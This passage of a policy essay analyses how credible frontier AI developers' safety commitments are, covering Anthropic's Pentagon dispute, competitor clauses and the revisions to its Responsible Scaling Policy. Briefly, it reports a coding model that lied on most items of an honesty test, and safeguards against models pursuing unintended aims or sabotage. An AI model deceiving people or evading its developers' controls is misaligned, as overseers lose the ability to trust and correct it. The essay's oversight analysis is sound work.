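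If the developer keeps one promise that is easy to keep, the odds that it is resolute become 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06 to 1, and the observer's confidence rises from 50% to about 51%. Keeping ten such promises raises the odds to (0.95/0.90)^10, or 1.72 to 1, which is about 63%. Keeping a single promise that is hard to keep raises them to 0.95/0.20, or 4.75 to 1, which is about 83%. The developer would have to keep 29 easy promises to raise the odds as much.

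Even the figure for ten easily kept promises is too high, because it assumes that each is an independent test. If a developer has published ten risk reports on time during a period when no rival was close, the same easy conditions explain all ten. In the extreme case, the ten reports count as one, and the observer's estimate returns to 51%.

Observers often can't tell how much a promise cost to keep. If there is an even chance that it cost little, an opportunist would have kept it 55% of the time (the average of 90% and 20%), and the observer's confidence rises only to 63%. One kept promise of uncertain cost therefore raises confidence about as much as ten that were known to cost little. This gives a developer that wants credit for a sacrifice good reason to show outsiders what it cost.

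The evidence can also become outdated, because the people in charge may change, or may change their minds as great power comes within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. If there is a 30% chance that a resolute developer has become an opportunist since its expensive test, the observer's confidence that the developer is resolute falls from 83% to 58%.

### Questions to ask of a kept promise

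When a developer says that it has kept its word, the calculation suggests that outsiders should first ask whether the case was binding, meaning that the threshold required the developer to do something it would not otherwise have done. A developer that tests a model, finds it below the threshold and releases it on schedule has followed its policy without having to give anything up.

If the case was binding, outsiders need to know how much the developer expected to lose by complying when it made the decision, minus whatever it expected to gain in goodwill. A company that expected to lose a million dollars and then lost a billion has shown only that it was willing to lose a million. The kind of loss also matters, since a developer may be willing to give up revenue but unwilling to let a rival get ahead.

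Observers should also ask whether the developer would have done the same for another reason. It may have too little computing power to serve a new model to everyone, benefit from the publicity of having a product too dangerous to sell, or fear a lawsuit. An accident may also have left it little choice, which is one reason OpenAI's 2026 pauses are hard to interpret. If there is a 50% chance that such a reason would have forced any developer to act the same way, seeing a developer keep an expensive promise raises an observer's confidence to only 62%, instead of 83%.

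### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense is probably the most expensive public test of a developer's restrictions so far. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wouldn't allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to back down or lose a $200 million contract and be put on what was effectively a government blacklist, according to Duffy and Eadicicco's CNN report, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*.

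Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

The dispute was still in the courts in late November. The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company won one case and lost the other, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could keep barring its contractors from using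 Claude in their work for the department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree.

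Anthropic's restrictions clearly required it to give something up in this case, though they limited how a customer could use its models and did not involve a capability threshold. The cost was high, and Anthropic could foresee much of it because Hegseth had threatened the blacklist before the company refused. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business, but Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* points out that this is the company's own estimate. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November.

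Anthropic had other reasons to refuse. On social media, AI researchers praised its stance, and Anthropic competes with other developers to hire them. It also thought AI was too unreliable to operate weapons, so a fatal mistake could have damaged its reputation. An opportunistic company might have refused for these reasons, but many would surely have taken the contract and avoided a fight with the government. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will accept a large financial loss to keep some of its promises.

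Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demands is much weaker evidence that it would stop at a safety threshold while rivals carried on. Refusing one customer didn't require it to stop training models or selling them to anyone else. In the same week, the company dropped its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping wouldn't help anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic could have used much the same argument to give in to the Pentagon, which had other developers to turn to. It rejected the argument in that case, where keeping its promise threatened a contract rather than its position against competitors.

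The dispute may also have made such promises harder for others to keep. In an October court filing, seventeen former national security officials argued that no company can honor a commitment to safety if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could get it blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A June directive had already required government agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In the terms used above, the government raised C, the cost of keeping the promise, and if C exceeds B + V, even a resolute developer will give in.

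### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic has also limited access to its Mythos models, which have advanced cybersecurity abilities, instead of offering them to the general public. At first sight this is closer to what a safety threshold is meant to achieve, because the company is giving up some sales of a valuable product.

But it is hard to call this a case of a rule binding the company, because in February 2026 Anthropic had replaced its earlier requirements with a policy it described as "public goals" rather than "hard commitments". Voluntarily restricting a model may reflect good judgment, but it isn't evidence that the company will obey a rule when it would rather not.

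How much Anthropic loses by restricting a model is also uncertain. It gives up sales to the customers it excludes, but it can still charge the others, and it frees computing power for other uses. It can also use the restricted model in its own research, so limiting access needn't slow its progress toward the next model and may hardly threaten its lead over rivals.

An opportunist would also have several reasons to withhold a powerful model. Withholding it attracts attention, and a developer whose model helped criminals break into a hospital could face lawsuits. Governments have also begun to press for restrictions. Chatham House describes a shift toward ad hoc government control, including a June 2026 order that asked developers to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of safety testing before general release. OpenAI reportedly limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's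 request. Outsiders who didn't know about the request might have given OpenAI credit for a decision that the government had prompted.

A careful developer also might not always restrict such a model, since defenders can use it to find weaknesses before attackers do. Ferren argues in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that recent restrictions on advanced models are undermining American cybersecurity. If a resolute developer might reasonably have chosen wider access, the restriction is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic is resolute.

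The Mythos releases are therefore modest evidence in Anthropic's favor. They would be stronger evidence if a rival had put an equally capable model on general sale and Anthropic had kept its own restricted despite visibly losing customers.

### Amodei's claim of forgone revenue

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a broader claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay that mostly proposes ways to slow AI development. He writes that "at many points" Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. His mention of the lead is important because the Pentagon dispute didn't test whether Anthropic would sacrifice it.

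Claiming to have made a sacrifice gives outsiders little reason to believe a promise unless they can check the claim. To apply the questions above, they would need to know when Anthropic made each sacrifice, what it expected to lose, and what else might explain the decision.

The essay also gives a reason to think that the benefits of some responsible practices made up for their drawbacks. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of one of these practices, and that when they tell the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in adopting it. This may be an excellent way to spread good practices, but if a practice attracts talented engineers, an opportunistic company will adopt it too, so outsiders can't infer much about a company's resolve from its decision to adopt the practice.

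The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely, was not persuaded by the claim. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he replied that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. At other times, he wrote, circumstances force its decision in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

Broken promises matter a great deal to the calculation. If the developer in the Bayesian example keeps one expensive promise and breaks another, the odds that it is resolute are (0.95 × 0.05) to (0.20 × 0.80), or about 0.3 to 1. The observer's confidence that it is resolute falls from 83% after the kept promise to 23% after the broken one. A list of only the sacrifices a developer made to keep its promises can therefore mislead even if it is accurate.

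That result is too harsh on a company like Anthropic, because the example allows for only two kinds of developer. A real developer may be resolute about how customers use its models and opportunistic about falling behind its rivals. That description fits Anthropic's behavior in February 2026 better than either pure type does, so observers would do better to keep a separate estimate for each kind of promise. For a promise to stop while competitors continue, useful evidence would be dated cases in which Anthropic expected stopping to lose it ground to a rival, including those in which it decided not to stop.

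## Clauses that let thresholds move when rivals do

When a developer's model reaches a threshold and a careless rival is close behind, the developer can stop alone or break its promise. Some developers have added a third option to their policies, a competitor clause that lets them change their requirements in response to what rivals do. A developer with such a clause can lower its safeguards and still follow its policy.

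Such a clause makes a developer's promise to stop more credible, because few people would believe that a company would stop regardless of what its rivals did. But it exempts the cases where stopping would be most expensive, which are also the cases where outsiders most want a promise. The promise's value therefore depends on how wide the exception is and who decides whether it applies.

### What the clauses allow

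Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, had a narrow exception that let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was heading for an imminent global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. It applied if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its requirements, reasoning that its own contribution to the danger would be small. It would also acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and try to persuade the US government to act, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling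 Policy v3* (2026).

OpenAI's clause of April 2025 is stricter. If another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards for that kind of capability, but only on four conditions, which *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarizes. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has arisen, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it.

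In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the company's earlier footnote with a procedure. The policy allows "marginal risk analysis", in which Anthropic argues that its models add relatively little to the danger that other AI systems already pose. If Anthropic relies partly on this argument to go ahead while the risk across the industry is high, it must publish its reasoning.

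| | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | A rival builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic points to rivals to justify going ahead |
| Who confirms it | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic, with its board's and trustees' approval if the argument plays a major role |
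| What it must disclose | The overall level of risk, including its own | The change, and evidence that its safeguards are still better than the rival's | How it compares with rivals, how this affected its decision, and what it did to promote regulation |
| Floor | None stated | Just above the rival | Its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons |

In each case the developer decides for itself whether its rival has been careless. It will often have little evidence, because a rival's monitoring and security are mostly invisible from outside. The developer also has a commercial interest in concluding that they are poor. OpenAI promises to confirm the facts rigorously, but it doesn't say what evidence would be enough or require anyone else to check it.

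OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using its adjustment clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers factors including the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies have already released. A careless rival could therefore lower the standard in an ordinary release decision, where OpenAI hasn't promised to announce an adjustment or to keep its safeguards stronger than that rival's.

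Google DeepMind and Meta have used looser wording. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it didn't specify what would trigger a change or what minimum safeguards it would keep. Meta's framework from the same month made comparison with rivals part of the threshold. A model reached the highest risk level only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, so if a rival released an equally capable model first, Meta's model could fall below the threshold without Meta having to invoke an exception or announce a change.

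OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its framework, and the new version may not include the current clause. In late September, the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

### How far a relative floor can fall

OpenAI's rule that its safeguards must stay better than a careless rival's is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it still leaves OpenAI a lot of room to weaken them.

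Suppose three developers sell equally capable models, and 1,000 people a year try to use them for serious attacks. Of these, 600 use a careless developer's model, whose safeguards block only 20% of attempts, so 480 succeed. Two careful developers, A and B, each face 200 attempts and block 95%, so 10 succeed with each model. In total, 500 attacks succeed each year.

A and B both have a clause like OpenAI's. The floor allows each to fall to 21%, just above the careless developer. At that level, 158 attacks would succeed at each, and the total would rise to 796. A and B would have given up most of their protection, but both could still truthfully say they were more careful than the rival.

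The condition about overall risk ought to prevent a 59% increase in one step, since that is surely meaningful, but A and B can fall gradually. Suppose each considers an increase of up to 5% too small to matter. A can then let 25 more attacks succeed by blocking 82.5% of attempts instead of 95%. B measures its own change from the new total of 525, so it can add 26. If they continue in turn, both reach the floor after ten adjustments, none of which raises the overall risk by more than 5%. They could avoid this by always measuring from the original 500, but OpenAI's clause doesn't specify a baseline.

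Safeguards can fall even faster if attackers are free to choose the weakest model. All 1,000 would then already be using the careless developer's model, and 800 would succeed. If A and B weaken their safeguards until they stop only 21% of attackers, the total stays at 800, so they can make the change in one step and correctly report that it did no harm. But if the careless developer later goes bankrupt or a government bans its model, the attackers move to A and B, and 790 of them succeed, compared with 50 under the original safeguards. OpenAI's clause sets no deadline for restoring the safeguards it had removed.

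With a relative floor, the least careful company in the industry determines how far the others may lower their standards. A fixed floor works better because it doesn't depend on what rivals do. If A and B had promised to block at least 80% of attempts regardless, the total in the first version of the example could not have risen above 560.

Real safeguards are also harder to rank than these percentages. One company may monitor its users more closely while another does more to keep criminals from getting access. A developer that wants to claim it is still ahead can choose the comparison that favors it.

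### Lowering when others lower, stopping when others stop

A developer could also write the opposite clause, promising to stop or add safeguards if its rivals do. The two clauses look equivalent at first, because both require the developer to be careful if every rival is and excuse it from being careful if one is reckless.

A clause for lowering safeguards and a clause for stopping have different effects when the developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under the first, the developer keeps to a high standard unless it has evidence that a rival is careless, whereas under the second it carries on until it has evidence that its rivals are careful. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic moved from the first kind of clause to the second in February 2026.

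A developer may find it hard to get evidence that its rivals are careful. Suppose it has four rivals, all with strong safeguards, and a 70% chance of confirming this for each one. If the chances are independent, it can confirm it for all four only 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A promise to match the others would therefore usually not take effect, even though every rival is careful. A clause for lowering safeguards would keep the developer at its original standard in the same situation, unless it mistook a careful rival for a careless one.

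The one real advantage of the clause for stopping is that it gives a careful company a reason to show rivals its safeguards, because good evidence would oblige the rivals to match them. Under a clause for lowering safeguards, a company can influence its rivals mainly by being careless.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for instance, help people with limited resources make biological weapons. Anthropic left the higher levels mostly undefined. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's explanation that, if the company falls behind its own requirements, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

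The commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards remained in the policy through several revisions. The October 2024 version kept it but widened the exception for reckless rivals. In May 2025, when Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect and narrowed part of its security standard, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

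Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that language. It separated the plans Anthropic would pursue regardless of what other companies did from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. Some earlier promises became recommendations. The most important was security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model's weights, which Anthropic had expected to need at higher capability levels.

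It also dropped an obligation that might soon have applied. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had identified and dealt with the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a single, much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

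The timing looks bad, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the rule to avoid it. Anthropic voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, said staff had been able to read early discussion of a new approach since January 2025.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did. The new policy is firmer in this respect than the old one, which had a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower any of its requirements. But the new policy is much weaker for the more dangerous models that Anthropic had not yet built.

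### What version 3.0 still promises

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the new threshold for speeding up AI research.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

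In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay its own work until it can.

The last situation applies to less capable models too. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

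The first promise is relatively easy to keep because it ends when Anthropic loses its lead. The second could put Anthropic at a disadvantage, since rivals that had all solved a safety problem it had not could continue while it stopped. But the second promise applies only when there is strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations has arisen.

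The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay when a careless rival is close behind, though Anthropic may still decide to pause under the new policy. Competitive pressure is greatest when such a rival is close, and the old policy's default was to pause unless Anthropic invoked its exception.

### Roadmaps and risk reports

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists nonbinding goals for improving the company's safeguards, with target dates. Anthropic intends the goals to be ambitious but achievable, grades its own progress in public, and says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them.

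Anthropic has met several of its roadmap goals. By April 2026 it had launched research projects on unusually strong security and completed a report on its data retention policies. In October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, nearly three months early, according to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The goal required the system to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. When Anthropic set this goal, it had only moderate confidence that it would succeed. The October roadmap also includes a policy framework on the pace of AI development, planned for January 15, 2027, at the latest, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

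A company that chooses roadmap goals because it can achieve them is unlikely to choose one that requires it to fall behind a rival. If Anthropic meets its roadmap goals, outsiders have good evidence that it is working on safety but very little evidence about whether it would pause.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months that assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it decided to go ahead. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's contribution is small relative to that of rivals' models. Williams and Freund note that no other frontier developer gave such explanations in a structured way, though Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work, and outside reviewers see the reports only in certain cases.

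A Risk Report could make a future retreat more visible than the old footnote would have. If the argument about rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose Anthropic's directors. However, the report may come after the decision it explains, and neither the board nor the trustees have to find that the risk is acceptable in absolute terms.

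### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, stated that the company could pause even when the appendix didn't require it to. Anthropic called this a clarification and said it had also been true of version 3.0. By version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the appendix said that in cases it didn't cover, the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer.

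This may have reassured readers who had worried about the lost promise, but a company can pause whether or not its policy provides for it. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company has strongly considered something and decided against it.

A change to the definition of a highly capable model may matter more, because the promises to delay depend on that definition. Under version 3.4, the threshold is reached if Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic added that progress at a constant rate would not meet the second test, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

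Suppose AI tools let Anthropic's researchers do three times as much work, but new discoveries have become three times as hard to make. Progress continues at the old rate, so the second test isn't met, and neither promise to delay applies unless the models could replace the whole staff. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady rate might simply continue. That is reasonable to measure, but it means AI could do a great deal of the company's research before the strongest remaining promises took effect.

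The other revisions mostly changed procedures and other thresholds. Version 3.2 gave the trustees more say over outside reviews, and version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic's main argument was about careless rivals setting the pace, and Jared Kaplan made the same argument to Time. He denied that the company was making a U-turn and said it would match or outdo its competitors if all of them were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risks.

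Competition alone doesn't explain why Anthropic changed its mind, since it already had formidable rivals in 2023. Anthropic concedes in the new policy that the situation it describes, in which a cautious developer pauses while others rush ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons, based more on what it had learned. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give governments and other companies a clear signal to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time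 such studies finished.

Anthropic had expected to need help from governments at the highest levels of capability, but the US government was now more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had envisioned also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organization RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would violate the spirit of the policy.

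Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that a strict rule can make a company less honest in assessing its own models. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would force the company to pause, its staff have a reason not to declare it. Karnofsky also believed that nobody knew enough to choose good binding commitments in advance, and that a company might end up giving up a great deal for very little safety. He thought that if Anthropic paused alone in the current political climate, it would look alarmist and help its rivals attract money and staff.

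These arguments are serious. The ones about ambiguous thresholds and distorted incentives would apply even to a company with no competitors, and they support better tests, or outside judges with no stake in the answer, at least as strongly as they support dropping the pause. The argument about politics best explains what had changed since 2023.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Many critics were less upset about the decision than about what Anthropic's staff had said beforehand. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. When Anthropic dropped the promise, a board member used the same image to describe what the company was moving away from, according to Semafor's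 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Mowshowitz collects other examples. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Hubinger later explained that he had meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. He had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, which stood at about 0% by April 2026.

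The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic had benefited from this impression. He said it had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and make the case for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. If he is right, this is an example of the time inconsistency problem.

Thomas agreed that the original text and many employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this deserved criticism. He also thought the policy had played some part in recruitment. But he disputed the claim about regulation, since the early commitments were meant to make it easier to write similar rules into law by showing that they worked. They proved hard to specify years in advance, and he considered it an advantage that this had emerged under a voluntary policy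 before legislators copied it.

Mowshowitz's complaint was mainly about trust. He approved of Anthropic's openness and thought withdrawing the promise publicly showed more integrity than quietly breaking it later or changing the policy just before a release. He didn't think Anthropic should pause just because it had once said it would. But people had relied on the promise, and he thought a company that makes a promise it can't keep should face a penalty even if it is right to abandon it. Public anger was the old policy's only means of enforcement, so defenders who treated the anger as unreasonable were objecting to that enforcement. He suggested that Anthropic now say it "intends" to do things instead of saying it is "committed" to them.

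Williams and Freund came to view the change more favorably. They disliked it at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought an actual pause would have been a credible warning that might have prompted governments to act, whereas a report describing unacceptable risks would attract less attention. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and it had never promised to do so unconditionally, because its commitment included an exception for careless rivals.

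One analysis describes three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper and used the exception when the time came, which would have given it a reason to understate its own contribution to the danger. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. The analysis favors the third option, despite the concern that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra transparency. It also argues that Anthropic should have campaigned harder for regulation if it believed competition was the problem, and that it could have made more promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

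The comparison is persuasive as far as it goes. A promise that insiders expect to abandon misleads everyone else, and outsiders can plan better once they know what insiders expect. But the case for openness in February 2026 doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have let people believe the promise for the previous two years. In 2023, it could have said that it would pause only if its main rivals did the same. That promise would have been less impressive, but legislators and recruits would have known how much they could rely on it.

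A later decision by Anthropic complicates the critics' case a little. In November 2026, nine months after giving up its promise, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mowshowitz had said in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, and this may turn out to be such a case. The pause shows that a company can hold back without a rule that requires it. But it is narrower than the original promise, which also covered training, and without a rule outsiders can't predict when Anthropic will pause again.

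### When the author can amend the rule

Anthropic's policy always openly allowed the company to revise it, and this is the simplest defense of the company. But if Anthropic could drop any requirement whenever it no longer thought the requirement wise, then the policy only ever described its current intentions.

More than a year passed between the early discussions that Thomas described and Anthropic's new policy. The board had to approve the change, Anthropic had to explain it publicly, and its reputation suffered. A rule that takes a year to change can bind a company that reaches a threshold unexpectedly, but it does much less to bind one that can see the threshold coming and start the revision early.

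Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels, so the promise to pause apparently never came due. Anthropic therefore didn't reach a threshold and refuse to stop, and the episode doesn't show what it would have done if it had still been bound. The episode does affect how much weight to give a developer's record of compliance, because a company can keep a clean record by always amending its rules before they become burdensome.

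Anthropic has not since made the policy harder to amend. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the trustees, who have no veto. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

A waiting period for changes that weaken the policy could make a developer keep its promise to stop. In the earlier numerical example, a developer gained 3.5 by not stopping for three months. It amended its policy because it lost only 3 by doing so, whereas it would have lost 5 by openly breaking its promise. If the waiting period were six months, an amendment would take effect too late to help, and the developer would stop because it would lose more by breaking its promise than it would gain. If a close rival raised the gain to 8, it would break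 the promise despite the waiting period. Changes that strengthen the policy could take effect at once, as could corrections approved by an independent body. But a board that can amend the policy can also shorten the waiting period, unless someone outside the company has the power to stop it.

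## How thresholds weaken without being openly broken

Anthropic announced that it was dropping its promise to pause, but developers can also weaken a threshold more quietly, by reading it narrowly, loosening a detail just before it applies, rushing the tests, or never finishing something they promised. None of this has to be dishonest, and outsiders may take months to notice it.

### Wording that is hard to violate

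In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classified as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that under OpenAI's framework this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' policies. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It said it had no robust way to test for that ability.

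On this reading, the requirement depends on an ability that OpenAI can't reliably measure, so it might never apply. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the original wording was clear. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the problem, but nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the dispute before the release.

xAI wrote a much more precise rule, with little more success. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models do. A precise limit is of little use if the developer can decide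 afterwards which models it covers.

The most detailed grading of frameworks suggests that loose wording is normal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria give equal weight to how a company identifies risks, analyzes them, reduces them and governs its own decisions. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

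Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Google DeepMind at 20%, xAI at 16% and Cohere, in last place, at 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could verify. The researchers also found wording that had become looser over time. Google DeepMind had written that it would update its safety arguments as it learned from testing, but its September 2025 version says only that it may do so if it considers this necessary.

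These scores measure documents, so a careful company that writes little will do badly. The standard is also demanding for such a young industry.

### Revising a rule as it comes due

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed the security standard its next model would have to meet. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under its stricter ASL-3 protections.

The standard for protecting a model's weights from theft had already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all "sophisticated insiders", a group that included any employee with access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

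Anthropic argued that theft played little part in the dangers the standard was meant to address. An amateur who wants help with a biological weapon is unlikely to begin by stealing a model, and a model that automates AI research inside the company is dangerous whether or not anyone steals it. This is reasonable up to a point, but a more capable thief could steal the weights for other reasons and leak them, and the amateur could then use the model without safeguards. Criminals also often break into companies through an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own staff from stealing the weights may not be able to stop outsiders either.

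Anthropic didn't say how many employees had this kind of access. If only a few did, the revision was minor, but if most of its engineers did, Anthropic had given up a large part of the standard.

The timing suggests that Anthropic would have struggled to meet the old version, but it doesn't prove that the company was ever in breach. Anthropic may have had temporary protections that were too burdensome to keep. It also published a marked-up copy of the policy, so the change wasn't hidden. If it had made the same revision six months earlier, most people would have seen it as just a correction.

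Although the threshold weakened on one of the hardest requirements, it still led Anthropic to do a good deal of security work. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* lists more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed this protection, but its policy required it to act because it couldn't rule the danger out.

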